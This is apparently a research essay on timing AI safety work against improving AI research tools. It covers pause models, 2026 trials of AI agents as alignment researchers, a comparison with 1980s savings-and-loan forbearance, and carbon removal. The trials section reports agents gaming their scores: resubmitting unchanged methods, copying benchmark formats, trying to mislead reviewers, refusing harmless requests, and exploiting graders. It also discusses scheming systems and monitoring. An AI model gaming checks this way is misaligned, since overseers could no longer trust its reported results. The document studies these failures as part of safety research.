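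Even a modest improvement in tools can justify delaying a short period of research. Given the remaining danger shown in the table above, a one-month pause in month 12 is as valuable as one at the start if research has become 1.3 times as productive. Research would have to be 1.9 times as productive in month 15, and 5.3 times in month 17. So a lab with only a few weeks to spare might reasonably wait for a better tool, even if a lab that can pause for a year should start at once.

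*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also contains a comparison that is more favourable to late work than the pause table. Gan sets a year's pause against a cap on monthly risk, under which the lab slows down whenever it reaches the cap and moves the spare computing power into safety research. Because the danger comes mostly at the end, so does the slowdown. Gan adjusts both rules to use a year of delay and starts the pause at its best date. (The lab resumes at full effort after this pause, which is why the pause does slightly less good than before.)

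| Assumption about safety research | Fall in probability from a year's pause | Fall from a cap on monthly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.8 points | 10.5 points |
| Yield triples | 55.3 points | 65.0 points |
| Research speeds up as computing power grows | 67.8 points | 73.7 points |
| Half of knowledge fades | 41.9 points | −1.9 points |
| Yield is half the baseline | 35.0 points | −20.8 points |

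A threefold rise does not change when to take a fixed pause, but it makes a flexible late slowdown about ten points better than the pause. If research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the late slowdown is worse than doing nothing, because the lab spends many extra months with a dangerous system. The pause helps in every row. A planner who leaves research until late is relying on the tool to improve.

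### Learning from the real system

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on existential risk, expects safety research to speed up sharply once the AI system it is meant to make safe exists. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that until then, researchers can study only weaker predecessors. Afterward, they can test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

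With typical figures, risk in the model falls by 5 percent a year before the system exists, then at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year for some time after that. If the system is five years away and the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause before launch lasts 9.4 months. If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, the best plan in the model, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

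Bostrom gives a reason to hurry that is unrelated to research tools. His model counts only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and assumes that a successful superintelligence could save most of those still living. In this model, each year of delay therefore leads to deaths that Gan's model does not count. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

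The two models differ mainly in how much researchers can learn before the final system exists. In Gan's baseline, the usual safety effort removes 64 percent of later danger in its first year. Bostrom assumes 5 or 10 percent a year at that stage, and even the 1.3 years of the windfall remove only 48 percent. Neither figure for early work comes from data, but Gan's would justify starting early, while early work would achieve much less under Bostrom's.

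Their starting dates also differ. In Gan's model, "now" means the month in which AI has fully automated software engineering. Researchers by then have a very capable system to study and work with, so an immediate pause may come close to the one Bostrom recommends. Gan's result does not show that research done years earlier, on much weaker systems, would be equally valuable.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks such early research was worth little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in AI made little sense when it was first proposed in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight",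 and believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

On this account, waiting from 2023 to 2026 was sensible because the yield rose. The same argument could always justify waiting another year, since next year's models will presumably teach researchers more. Amodei wants developers to slow down now because danger is also rising quickly. In Gan's terms, w is growing and the time to use A is running out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, but rejects stopping or pausing development. Amodei runs a company that sells AI and has an interest in how strict such laws are. Gan sees the claim about today's models as a reason for optimism, but not as a number a regulator could rely on.

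### If the research turns out to be weak

An early pause is safer than a late one even if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while one beginning in month 15 would raise it by 7.7. The early pause helps because the first system is not very dangerous to keep running and the lab's computing power continues to grow, so the lab later passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. This assumes that faster progress does not make each step riskier. If it does, the rush after an early pause could be harmful too.

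Weak research also limits what a government can promise. Gan considers a government that wants to cap monthly risk at about 1.6 percent per company and guarantee a delay of no more than a year. No policy achieves both if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the baseline, but one does at 0.69 times or above. Under that policy, the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. By then its total computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its original capability research with an eighth of the total instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe would be 2 percent at baseline productivity and 8 percent at the lowest productivity for which the policy works. Customers would receive nothing for 30 months, so it is hard to imagine any company volunteering.

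Members of the AI Futures Project doubt that a year is enough. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a 15 percent cap on computing power for capability research from January 2027, which they estimate would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement by AI, by about a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to establish a more durable policy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI speeds up the research. This view corresponds to a low yield in Gan's model. At a quarter of the baseline yield, a year's pause lowers the probability only from 75 to 54 percent.

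### A planner's pause and a company's promise

Gan's planner waits until month 9.2 only because researchers will learn more by then and forget less. A company also has to consider its revenue, since a year's pause delays every later product by a year. If its cost share is low, it could prefer not to pause at all while saying it plans to pause in month 9.

The planner is also certain to pause when the time comes, while a company might not, especially with rivals close behind. In the case most favourable to waiting, an immediate pause lowers the probability by 44.8 points and a pause in month 9.2 lowers it by 47.9. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance that the later pause happens is above 94 percent. With the slower 36-month climb, the threshold is 88 percent.

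## Trials of AI systems as alignment researchers: which work can wait

A lab that postpones safety research until its AI systems can help is betting that those systems will do it well. In 2026, several groups tested AI systems as alignment researchers. The systems did very well on problems where success meant raising a score. There is much less evidence about work where people disagree on what counts as a good result.

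### Repairing ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the fullest trial in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built research agents on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, which employs Kirchner and supported Chen through its fellowship programme. Each team of five agents tried to fix one of ten kinds of misbehaviour in a small open model: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, compliance with jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, exploiting loopholes in a task, and concealing uncertainty.

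An agent began by reading a survey of earlier work. It then proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and shared the result with the whole team. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code of every method to enforce the rules.

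The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the improvements across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods that did well on these unseen benchmarks still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI system converses with another and tries to provoke it.

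For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to write down each training method they proposed. Chen and colleagues carried out the 30 ideas they submitted, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a researcher was paid $150.

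But the agents had a large advantage. They tested about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while the researchers could not test theirs. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the checks on general ability, which suggests how hard it is to get a method right without trying it. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. For deception, Anthropic reports 85 percent for the agents and 20 percent for the researchers, but the 20 percent is an average over six people's proposals. The best agent method was only 20 percent better than the best human one, and the central idea of both was to train the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly.

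The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the agents search quickly than that they have better ideas. Still, they did not seem to need a human idea to start from. They did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

A smaller trial came closer to what developers hope to do. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this specific score, which covered only ten failures, while production training has to address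 many more.

### Where the gains stopped

The agents' success depended on people choosing several good benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 percent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each given a single benchmark, also raised their scores on it but achieved almost nothing on the others.

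Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. Petri rates misbehaviour from 1 to 10, and lower ratings are safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods this way for each of two failures, so they leave open whether the gains really level off.

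The winning methods also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general ability missed these declines because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In a week-long run on a larger model, the top submission scored 48, against 22 for the eventual winner, partly by refusing harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and had made a rule against it. Without the rule, the agents would have appeared to do more than twice as well.

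A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of this affected the reported results, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

They also expect work on some failures to be much harder to automate. A new or rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents have no score to raise. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on something for days, which makes every experiment on them slow. Alignment research could then speed up less than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

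### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic had run an earlier experiment on a problem meant to resemble people supervising systems smarter than themselves. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from the labels, mistakes included. The aim is for the student to do as well as it would have done with correct labels. The score is

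(student's result − teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − teacher's result)

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, which was developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea in a simple way, so a better attempt might have worked.

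The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right and instructed the student model to choose it. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

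The researchers could disqualify these results because they knew the correct answers and could see how the agents had reached theirs. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in alignment research will move from having ideas to designing good tests. Anthropic calls the problem the agents worked on "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. A general solution to that problem would be valuable because it might help train AI systems to do research that people cannot score.

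### Errors that nobody notices

Much of alignment research has no such measure. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute separate crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. The paper's main concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

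Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps make the next one safe. At each step, the research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the new system is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). The plan could fail because the AI systems doing the research sabotage it, or because nobody finds a solution, in which case everyone at least knows that the problem remains. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that honest AI systems could still produce a convincing assessment that is wrong.

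Researchers cannot safely release a powerful system to see whether it does harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the real system. They also have to combine many results that may all be wrong for the same reason.

An invented example shows how much a mistake shared across studies can matter. Suppose a new system has a 50 percent chance of scheming, and each of ten studies would always clear a safe system but would clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent and all ten clear the system, the probability that it is scheming falls to 0.1 percent. But if there is a one in ten chance that the studies share a mistaken assumption and would clear any system, the probability is about 9 percent. Another hundred studies based on the same assumption would hardly lower it.

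Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes that AI systems share to be harder to find than the ones human researchers share. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal to the model under study that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". And AI systems produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

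In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light, and gave up the idea when the evidence contradicted it. But a developer who trusts a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

This argument is about what could happen, and nobody has measured how often such errors get past reviewers. Some early evidence suggests that reviewing is difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions.

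AI systems may not be good judges of their own work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

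These were not alignment tasks, and the models are improving quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best average in October had been 65 percent. It is reasonable to expect better research from next year's models, but it is less clear that they will also get better at recognising when their research is bad.

### The best case for waiting

The best argument for leaving work to AI systems is Carlsmith's, that there may be too much of it for people to do in time. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith says the problem might turn out to be easy, but doesn't want to count on that. If people cannot finish the work themselves even by starting early, they will need AI systems at some point.

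OpenAI set out to build an automated alignment researcher in 2023. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, because people can check it more easily. Much of the AI systems' early work would then be to help people find out how far to trust them. The systems could run large numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate other work, including methods for detecting scheming and for helping people judge work too hard for them to judge unaided.

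Google DeepMind similarly argued in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) that a developer can leave some risks from more capable systems until later. If safety research speeds up in parallel with AI development, the developer will notice those risks before they arise. Rapid progress would then still leave time to react. For example, if AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, safety researchers can do as much work between one level of capability and the next as they could before.

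The argument for waiting is weakest where it assumes that all safety research will speed up together. AI agents can already run experiments much faster than people, but foreseeing a new kind of risk is a poorly defined task with no score to optimize. A lab could run its experiments ten times faster without getting any quicker at noticing that it was measuring the wrong thing.

### Sorting the work

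*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) usefully divides alignment work into three types. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have decided what to aim for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular AI system safer, for example by checking its training data.

AI systems are likely to become good at empirical research even without safety researchers' help, because it takes much the same skills as capabilities research. Cotton-Barratt therefore sees little need to speed up this kind of automation. But automating experiments makes it more important to know what they should measure, and Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work.

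The trial on ten failures followed this division. Before the agents started, people chose the failures, read examples from each benchmark, set some benchmarks aside for later tests and decided which side effects to forbid. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul suggests that people could give even AI systems they do not trust tasks whose scores are easy to verify. It is much harder to design such a task to test whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

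Whether a piece of research can wait for better AI tools depends mainly on whether people could tell if an AI system had done it badly. If they have a reliable check, they can wait for the tool, check its work, and try something else if the work is poor. If they don't, they need to develop a check before they rely on the tool. They cannot leave that to the same tool without other evidence that it can develop checks well.

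| Work | How people could tell if it went badly | Can it wait for a better tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding training methods for well-measured failures | Unseen benchmarks and independent tests | Yes |
| Running large experiments that people have already designed | Repeating them | Yes |
| Choosing benchmarks and testing what they measure | Mostly by looking at examples | No |
| Looking for failures that nobody has measured | No general method | No |
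| Developing ways to judge work that people cannot check directly | Trials on problems with known answers | No, but AI can run the trials |
| Combining evidence into a safety assessment | No reliable method | No |
| Making a particular new system safer | Tests from earlier systems, if they still work | Until the system exists, but the tests cannot |

Even the work that can wait should not wait too long, since research does less good once most of the danger has passed.

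AI can help with the work that cannot wait. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses AI systems to help find them. They also suggest giving AI systems research problems that people have solved since the models were trained. In both cases the researchers know the answer, so they can measure how well a method of checking works. Today's agents could run many such trials, which is close to what Carlsmith has in mind.

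One objection is that the two kinds of research can't be cleanly separated. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, points out that experimental science may also depend heavily on conceptual thinking. If so, training AI systems on experimental results alone will not make them good scientists. The commenter adds that companies will then have a commercial reason to improve their systems' conceptual work, which would bring a more complete tool sooner. But people would still need a way to tell whether that work was any good.

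Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating conceptual research well would come close to solving the alignment problem, because the AI systems could then prepare the rest of the work. Waiting for AI systems that can do this research could therefore bring a very large benefit. But conceptual research is also the part of the work where it would be hardest to recognise a failure that looks convincing.

### What a check is worth

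The earlier worked example can put a value on being able to check the tool's work. Doing the research by hand has an expected total of 30. The tool costs 2, and the expected loss is then 10 if its work is sound, or 60 if it is unsound and nobody notices. Suppose the release waits for the research, and people do the research by hand if a check finds the tool's work unsound.

Let q now be the probability that the tool's work is sound, and c the share of unsound work that the check catches. The expected total is

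2 + 10q + (1 − q)(60 − 30c)

With q at 0.5, this is 37 without any check and 22 with a perfect one. A developer who cannot check the work should therefore ignore the tool and do the research by hand for 30. Using the tool becomes the better choice only if the check catches more than about 47 percent of unsound work. (This assumes that the check itself costs nothing and never rejects sound work.)

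Delaying the decision whether to rely on the tool has no option value for someone who will never learn whether its work is sound. Relying on it may still be a good bet. With q at 0.7, the expected total is 27 without a check, which is better than 30, and a perfect check would lower it to 18.

A check by the same AI system that did the work may have a low c, because the system could overlook the mistakes it tends to make. In the trial on ten failures, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the methods of other copies. This seems to have worked for catching broken rules, but it would be a weaker safeguard against a mistaken idea all the copies shared.

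The developer's incentives differ from society's. Suppose the developer bears a tenth of any loss and q is 0.5. If it uses the tool without a check, its expected cost is 5.5. A perfect check and a binding duty to redo unsound work raise that cost to 8.5, even though they lower the total for society from 37 to 22. Without the duty, the developer would save money by releasing the system even after the check had found a problem.

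A company in this position would gain from a faster research tool and lose from a reliable test of it, so it has little financial reason to pay for such tests, which are the work that most needs doing now. Developers also have motives other than money. Anthropic's researchers, for example, built checks on their agents and published the cheating they found.

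## Insolvent savings banks in the 1980s: a strict case of moral hazard

In the 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan associations, known as thrifts, stayed open for years after becoming insolvent. Their owners and regulators said they were waiting for a recovery. This was moral hazard in the strict sense, because a public insurer had guaranteed the deposits and would bear almost all of any further loss. Economists have since estimated the cost of the delay.

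A savings bank, or thrift, took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money to home buyers for decades at a fixed rate. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned. The mortgages also lost value. A $100,000 loan paying 8 percent might sell for only $80,000. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), reports that the industry made a profit of $0.8 billion in 1980 and a loss of $4.6 billion in 1981. By the end of 1982, 415 of about 3,300 thrifts owed more than their tangible assets were worth. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost $25 billion, while the fund that insured thrift deposits held $6.3 billion.

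### Why regulators waited

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated the thrifts and ran their insurance fund, let most insolvent thrifts keep operating. The honest argument for this leniency, which economists call forbearance, was that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates returned to normal. Many officials believed this, and they were partly right, since rates fell sharply in 1983 and many traditional thrifts became profitable again.

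But the Bank Board also had no money to do anything else. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public by closing many thrifts at once. So the Bank Board made the thrifts look healthier. It lowered the capital they had to hold from 5 to 3 percent of insured deposits and let them spread some losses over ten years. When a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one, the buyer could count the shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two thirds of the industry's reported capital.

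Regulators also had personal reasons to wait. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, argues that officials who admit to a large loss damage their reputations, while those who delay may have moved to a better job before anyone finds out. Kane's evidence comes from smaller insurance funds in Ohio and Maryland that failed in 1985. In Ohio, state examiners discovered in 1980 that a thrift called Home State was lending far too much to one securities firm. The losses were still small, and the examiners recommended strong action. Successive heads of the agency put it off, and the insurance fund approved every dividend Home State requested. The thrift eventually lost $145 million, more than the fund could cover.

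The regulators were therefore agents too, acting for taxpayers who did not have access to the same information. Some of the people deciding whether to let a thrift wait had as little to lose from further delay as its owners did.

### What the owners stood to gain

An invented example shows how deposit insurance changes the owners' choice. A bank has assets of 90 and insured deposits of 100. If it holds its assets safely, the insurer eventually pays the missing 10 and the owners get nothing. Suppose the owners can instead put everything into a venture that pays 130 with probability 0.2 and 60 otherwise. The average result is

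0.2 × 130 + 0.8 × 60 = 74

which is 16 less than the assets are worth now. If the venture succeeds, though, the owners keep the 30 left over after repaying depositors, and if it fails they lose nothing. Their expected gain is 6. The insurer has to cover a shortfall of 40 with probability 0.8, so its expected loss rises from 10 to 32. An owner who had to cover the whole shortfall would refuse the venture.

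A bank that is still solvent may also gamble. Suppose its assets are still 90 and its deposits are D. Playing safe leaves the owners with 90 − D, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × (130 − D). The gamble is worth more when D is above 80, so that the owners' capital is below 10, or about 11 percent of assets. With deposits of 85, for example, the owners expect 9 from gambling and 5 from playing safe. A 3 percent capital requirement would not discourage them.

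Even patient waiting moves some of the risk to the insurer. Suppose the bank keeps its mortgages, which are equally likely to be worth 105 or 75, depending on interest rates. Their expected value is still 90, so waiting causes no expected loss overall. But the owners' expected payoff is now 2.5, and the insurer's expected loss rises to 12.5.

The owners can also take money out. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, show that owners will deliberately bankrupt a firm if they can pay themselves more than it is worth and leave the debts to someone else. In the example, they might pay themselves 7 and lend the other 83 on overpriced building projects, which show high profits at first and eventually sell for 50.

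| What the owners do | Owners' expected gain | Insurer's expected loss | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the assets safely | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Wait for interest rates to fall | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Gamble on the venture | 6 | 32 | 16 |
| Take money out and lend carelessly | 7 | 50 | 33 |

The payment of 7 could even be legal. If the bank's books include goodwill of 20, it reports capital of 10, although without the goodwill it is 10 short. If it is required to hold capital of 3 percent of deposits, it must keep only 3, and the owners may take the other 7 as a dividend.

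### Telling hope from gambling and fraud

An insolvent savings bank could publish much the same accounts and make the same promise to recover whether it was waiting, gambling or stealing. To tell the difference, regulators had to look at how the owners behaved.

A first test for moral hazard is how much of their own money the owners had at stake. New thrifts had 20 years to reach the full capital requirement, so an investor with $2 million could build up $1.3 billion of assets within a year, having put up about 0.15 percent of the money. By contrast, some owners of troubled thrifts raised new capital from investors, which is hard to explain unless they expected the thrifts to recover.

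Rapid growth after insolvency was a warning sign, because a thrift that was only waiting for interest rates to fall did not need to multiply its lending. Such growth did not prove bad faith, since regulators hoped that thrifts would grow out of their difficulties. At Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, assets grew from about $13 million in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983. According to the FDIC, Empire and other Texas thrifts attracted deposits by paying about one percentage point more than commercial banks. Savers had no reason to ask how a thrift could afford this, since the government guaranteed their money.

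Ownership mattered too. A mutual thrift legally belongs to its depositors, who are too scattered to direct the managers or collect the winnings from a gamble. After 1982, a thrift with shareholders could have a single owner. Akerlof and Romer report that 26.8 percent of thrifts with shareholders failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1 percent of mutuals. Assets at the thrifts with shareholders more than quadrupled between 1982 and 1987, while assets at the mutuals hardly changed.

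Payments to owners and carelessness in lending were the best evidence of fraud. An owner who is gambling wants the gamble to succeed, so he has reason to choose borrowers carefully and keep expenses down. Akerlof and Romer point out that many failed thrifts kept poor records of their loans, and some did not ask borrowers to fill in an application. At Empire, developers and thrift owners traded land among themselves at rising prices, and a friendly appraiser used those prices to justify larger loans. Each loan included money for the developer's fee and several years of interest, so the thrift could report high income from a worthless project until the interest money ran out. Empire eventually paid finder's fees to people who brought in new "developers".

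People still dispute how common fraud was. *Thrift Failures* (1989), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed 26 thrifts that failed between January 1985 and September 1987. GAO's *Failed Thrifts* (1989) counted 85 referrals for suspected crimes at 19 of them, and 23 convictions by March 1989. A GAO official told Congress that there had been fraud or insider abuse at all 26, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fraud May Have Big Role in S&L Failures, GAO Says*. The chairman of the Bank Board put fraud at only 20 or 25 percent of failures. They could both be right if fraud was concentrated in the most expensive cases, because the 26 thrifts accounted for more than half of the insurer's estimated losses from failures in that period. Akerlof and Romer add up the costs at thrifts where investigators suspected fraud and get $54 billion, but they call this an order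 of magnitude at best, and it may include losses from the 1970s.

Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC Mess?*, describe work by Benston and Carhill, who found that many troubled thrifts had not taken excessive risks and concluded that forbearance had paid off for taxpayers. Kane and Yu disagree that it paid off, because when a thrift recovered, its private owners kept most of the gain, although the public had in effect supplied its capital for years without receiving a dividend.

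### The price of delay

Some thrifts did recover. Of 237 that were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules in 1982, 68 were solvent again by 1987, some because they had raised new capital. Another 92 had closed or merged, and 77 were still insolvent. But other thrifts got into trouble, so the number with negative tangible capital rose from 415 at the end of 1982 to 705 at the end of 1985. By then the main problem was bad property loans, which lower interest rates could not fix.

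The insurance fund was itself insolvent by the end of 1986. Two FDIC economists, Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, put the final cost of the 1,043 failures from 1986 to 1995 at $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of this, or 81 percent, and the thrift industry paid the other $29.1 billion. (Higher published figures often add the interest on the money that the government borrowed, which counts the same cost twice.)

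Delay caused only part of the increase from $25 billion to $153 billion. A debt grows with interest, and a property crash in the Southwest would have caused losses anyway. Akerlof and Romer try to allow for interest by estimating what the crisis would have cost if every thrift had behaved like the mutuals after 1982. In 1993 dollars, they put this at slightly less than $60 billion, compared with an actual cost of about $140 billion. The estimate depends on the mutuals having been otherwise similar to the other thrifts, but it suggests that more than half of the loss was avoidable.

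The insolvent thrifts also hurt sound competitors. They bid so hard for deposits that by 1987 every bank in Texas had to offer about half a percentage point more interest than banks elsewhere. Some commercial banks copied the thrifts' loose lending to keep their customers.

Mutual savings banks, which the FDIC supervised, show that waiting itself was not the mistake. They held mortgages similar to the thrifts' and suffered similar losses when interest rates rose. The FDIC had enough money to close the worst of them. It let others stay open and wait, but restricted their growth and gave them less freedom to make themselves look healthier in their accounts. From 1981 to 1986 it spent about $7 billion on an industry a quarter the size of the thrifts, equivalent to about $28 billion for the thrift industry.

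Kane and Yu also find that a short delay was a much better bet than an open-ended one. Between 1985 and 1988, delaying the closure of an insolvent thrift by no more than a year would have gained money about as often as it lost money, before counting indirect costs. Regulators lost money because they usually delayed for longer than a year.

### Rules for closing banks early

Congress abolished the Bank Board and its insurance fund in 1989, paid for the closures, tightened capital requirements and began to phase out the use of goodwill as capital. In 1991 a second law took away much of the regulators' freedom to wait. When a bank's capital runs low, they must now intervene promptly and choose the solution that costs the insurance fund least. The owners have to put in new money or give up the bank while it still has some value.

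In the numerical example, a regulator who acts when assets are worth 102 and deposits are 100 leaves the insurer with almost nothing to pay. Acting this early also shortens the time in which gambling is attractive to the owners. Higher capital requirements discourage gambling too, because the owners would have more to lose.

Ending forbearance was also expensive. Investors had bought failing thrifts on the understanding that they could count goodwill as capital, and many sued when the 1989 law changed the rule. The Supreme Court decided in 1996 that the government had broken its contracts. Curry and Shibut report that by July 2000, 141 buyers had sued, and judgments and settlements came to about $1.2 billion, much of it still under appeal.

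### What carries over to a promised technical fix

An AI developer that postpones safety work until a better research tool arrives can resemble the owners of an insolvent thrift in two ways. It can lose only its own money, while the profits from carrying on may be very large. It may also be allowed to carry on because it has promised a recovery. This permission is most valuable to a company in trouble, since a developer with little money and a poor competitive position has more reason to take a long shot than one with a profitable business to protect.

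The signs that separated honest thrifts from gamblers have rough equivalents among AI developers. A developer waiting in good faith should be willing to pay for work on the tool, hold back more dangerous systems until it arrives, and accept an end date for its permission to wait. The experience of the mutual savings banks suggests that a regulator can allow a wait on such terms. If the developer keeps building stronger systems at full speed, the problem the tool has to solve keeps growing, as the problem at the thrifts did. A regulator that grants permission should expect trouble withdrawing it, because companies and their investors will have made plans that depend on it.

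The comparison with AI developers has limits. Deposit insurance was an explicit guarantee, and it led savers to put money in bad thrifts. AI developers may hope for a rescue, but they have no such guarantee. Much of the risk they impose on others is therefore an externality.

A thrift's official accounts were misleading, but an economist could still judge its solvency by estimating what its mortgages would sell for and comparing that with its deposits. The 1991 rule works because regulators can measure capital before it runs out. Nobody can yet measure an AI developer's remaining margin of safety in the same way. A rule for stopping early would have to rely on tests and judgements that the developer could dispute, and the developer would often know more about them than anyone else.

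Finally, the government could pay for the thrifts' losses. Insured savers got their money back, and taxpayers could cover the enormous bill over several years. Congress could therefore correct the mistake of forbearance after seeing the results. If an AI system caused a catastrophe that killed many people or permanently took control away from them, no fund could fully compensate the victims, and there might be no later chance to write better rules.

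## Climate plans that rely on removing carbon later

Many plans for limiting global warming let countries emit more carbon dioxide (CO2) than the temperature target allows, and assume that someone will remove the excess from the air after 2050. There are decent reasons to wait, since removal may become much cheaper and later generations will probably be richer. But most of the people who choose to wait will be dead by the time the removal has to be paid for, and those who pay may not have been born yet. American taxpayers, by contrast, paid for the thrifts' losses within a few years and could vote against the politicians responsible.

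A carbon budget is the total CO2 that people can still emit without exceeding a temperature limit. A plan overshoots if its emissions exceed the budget for a time and later removal has to make up the difference. These plans most often use bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants absorb CO2 as they grow, power stations burn them, and the operators capture the CO2 and bury it.

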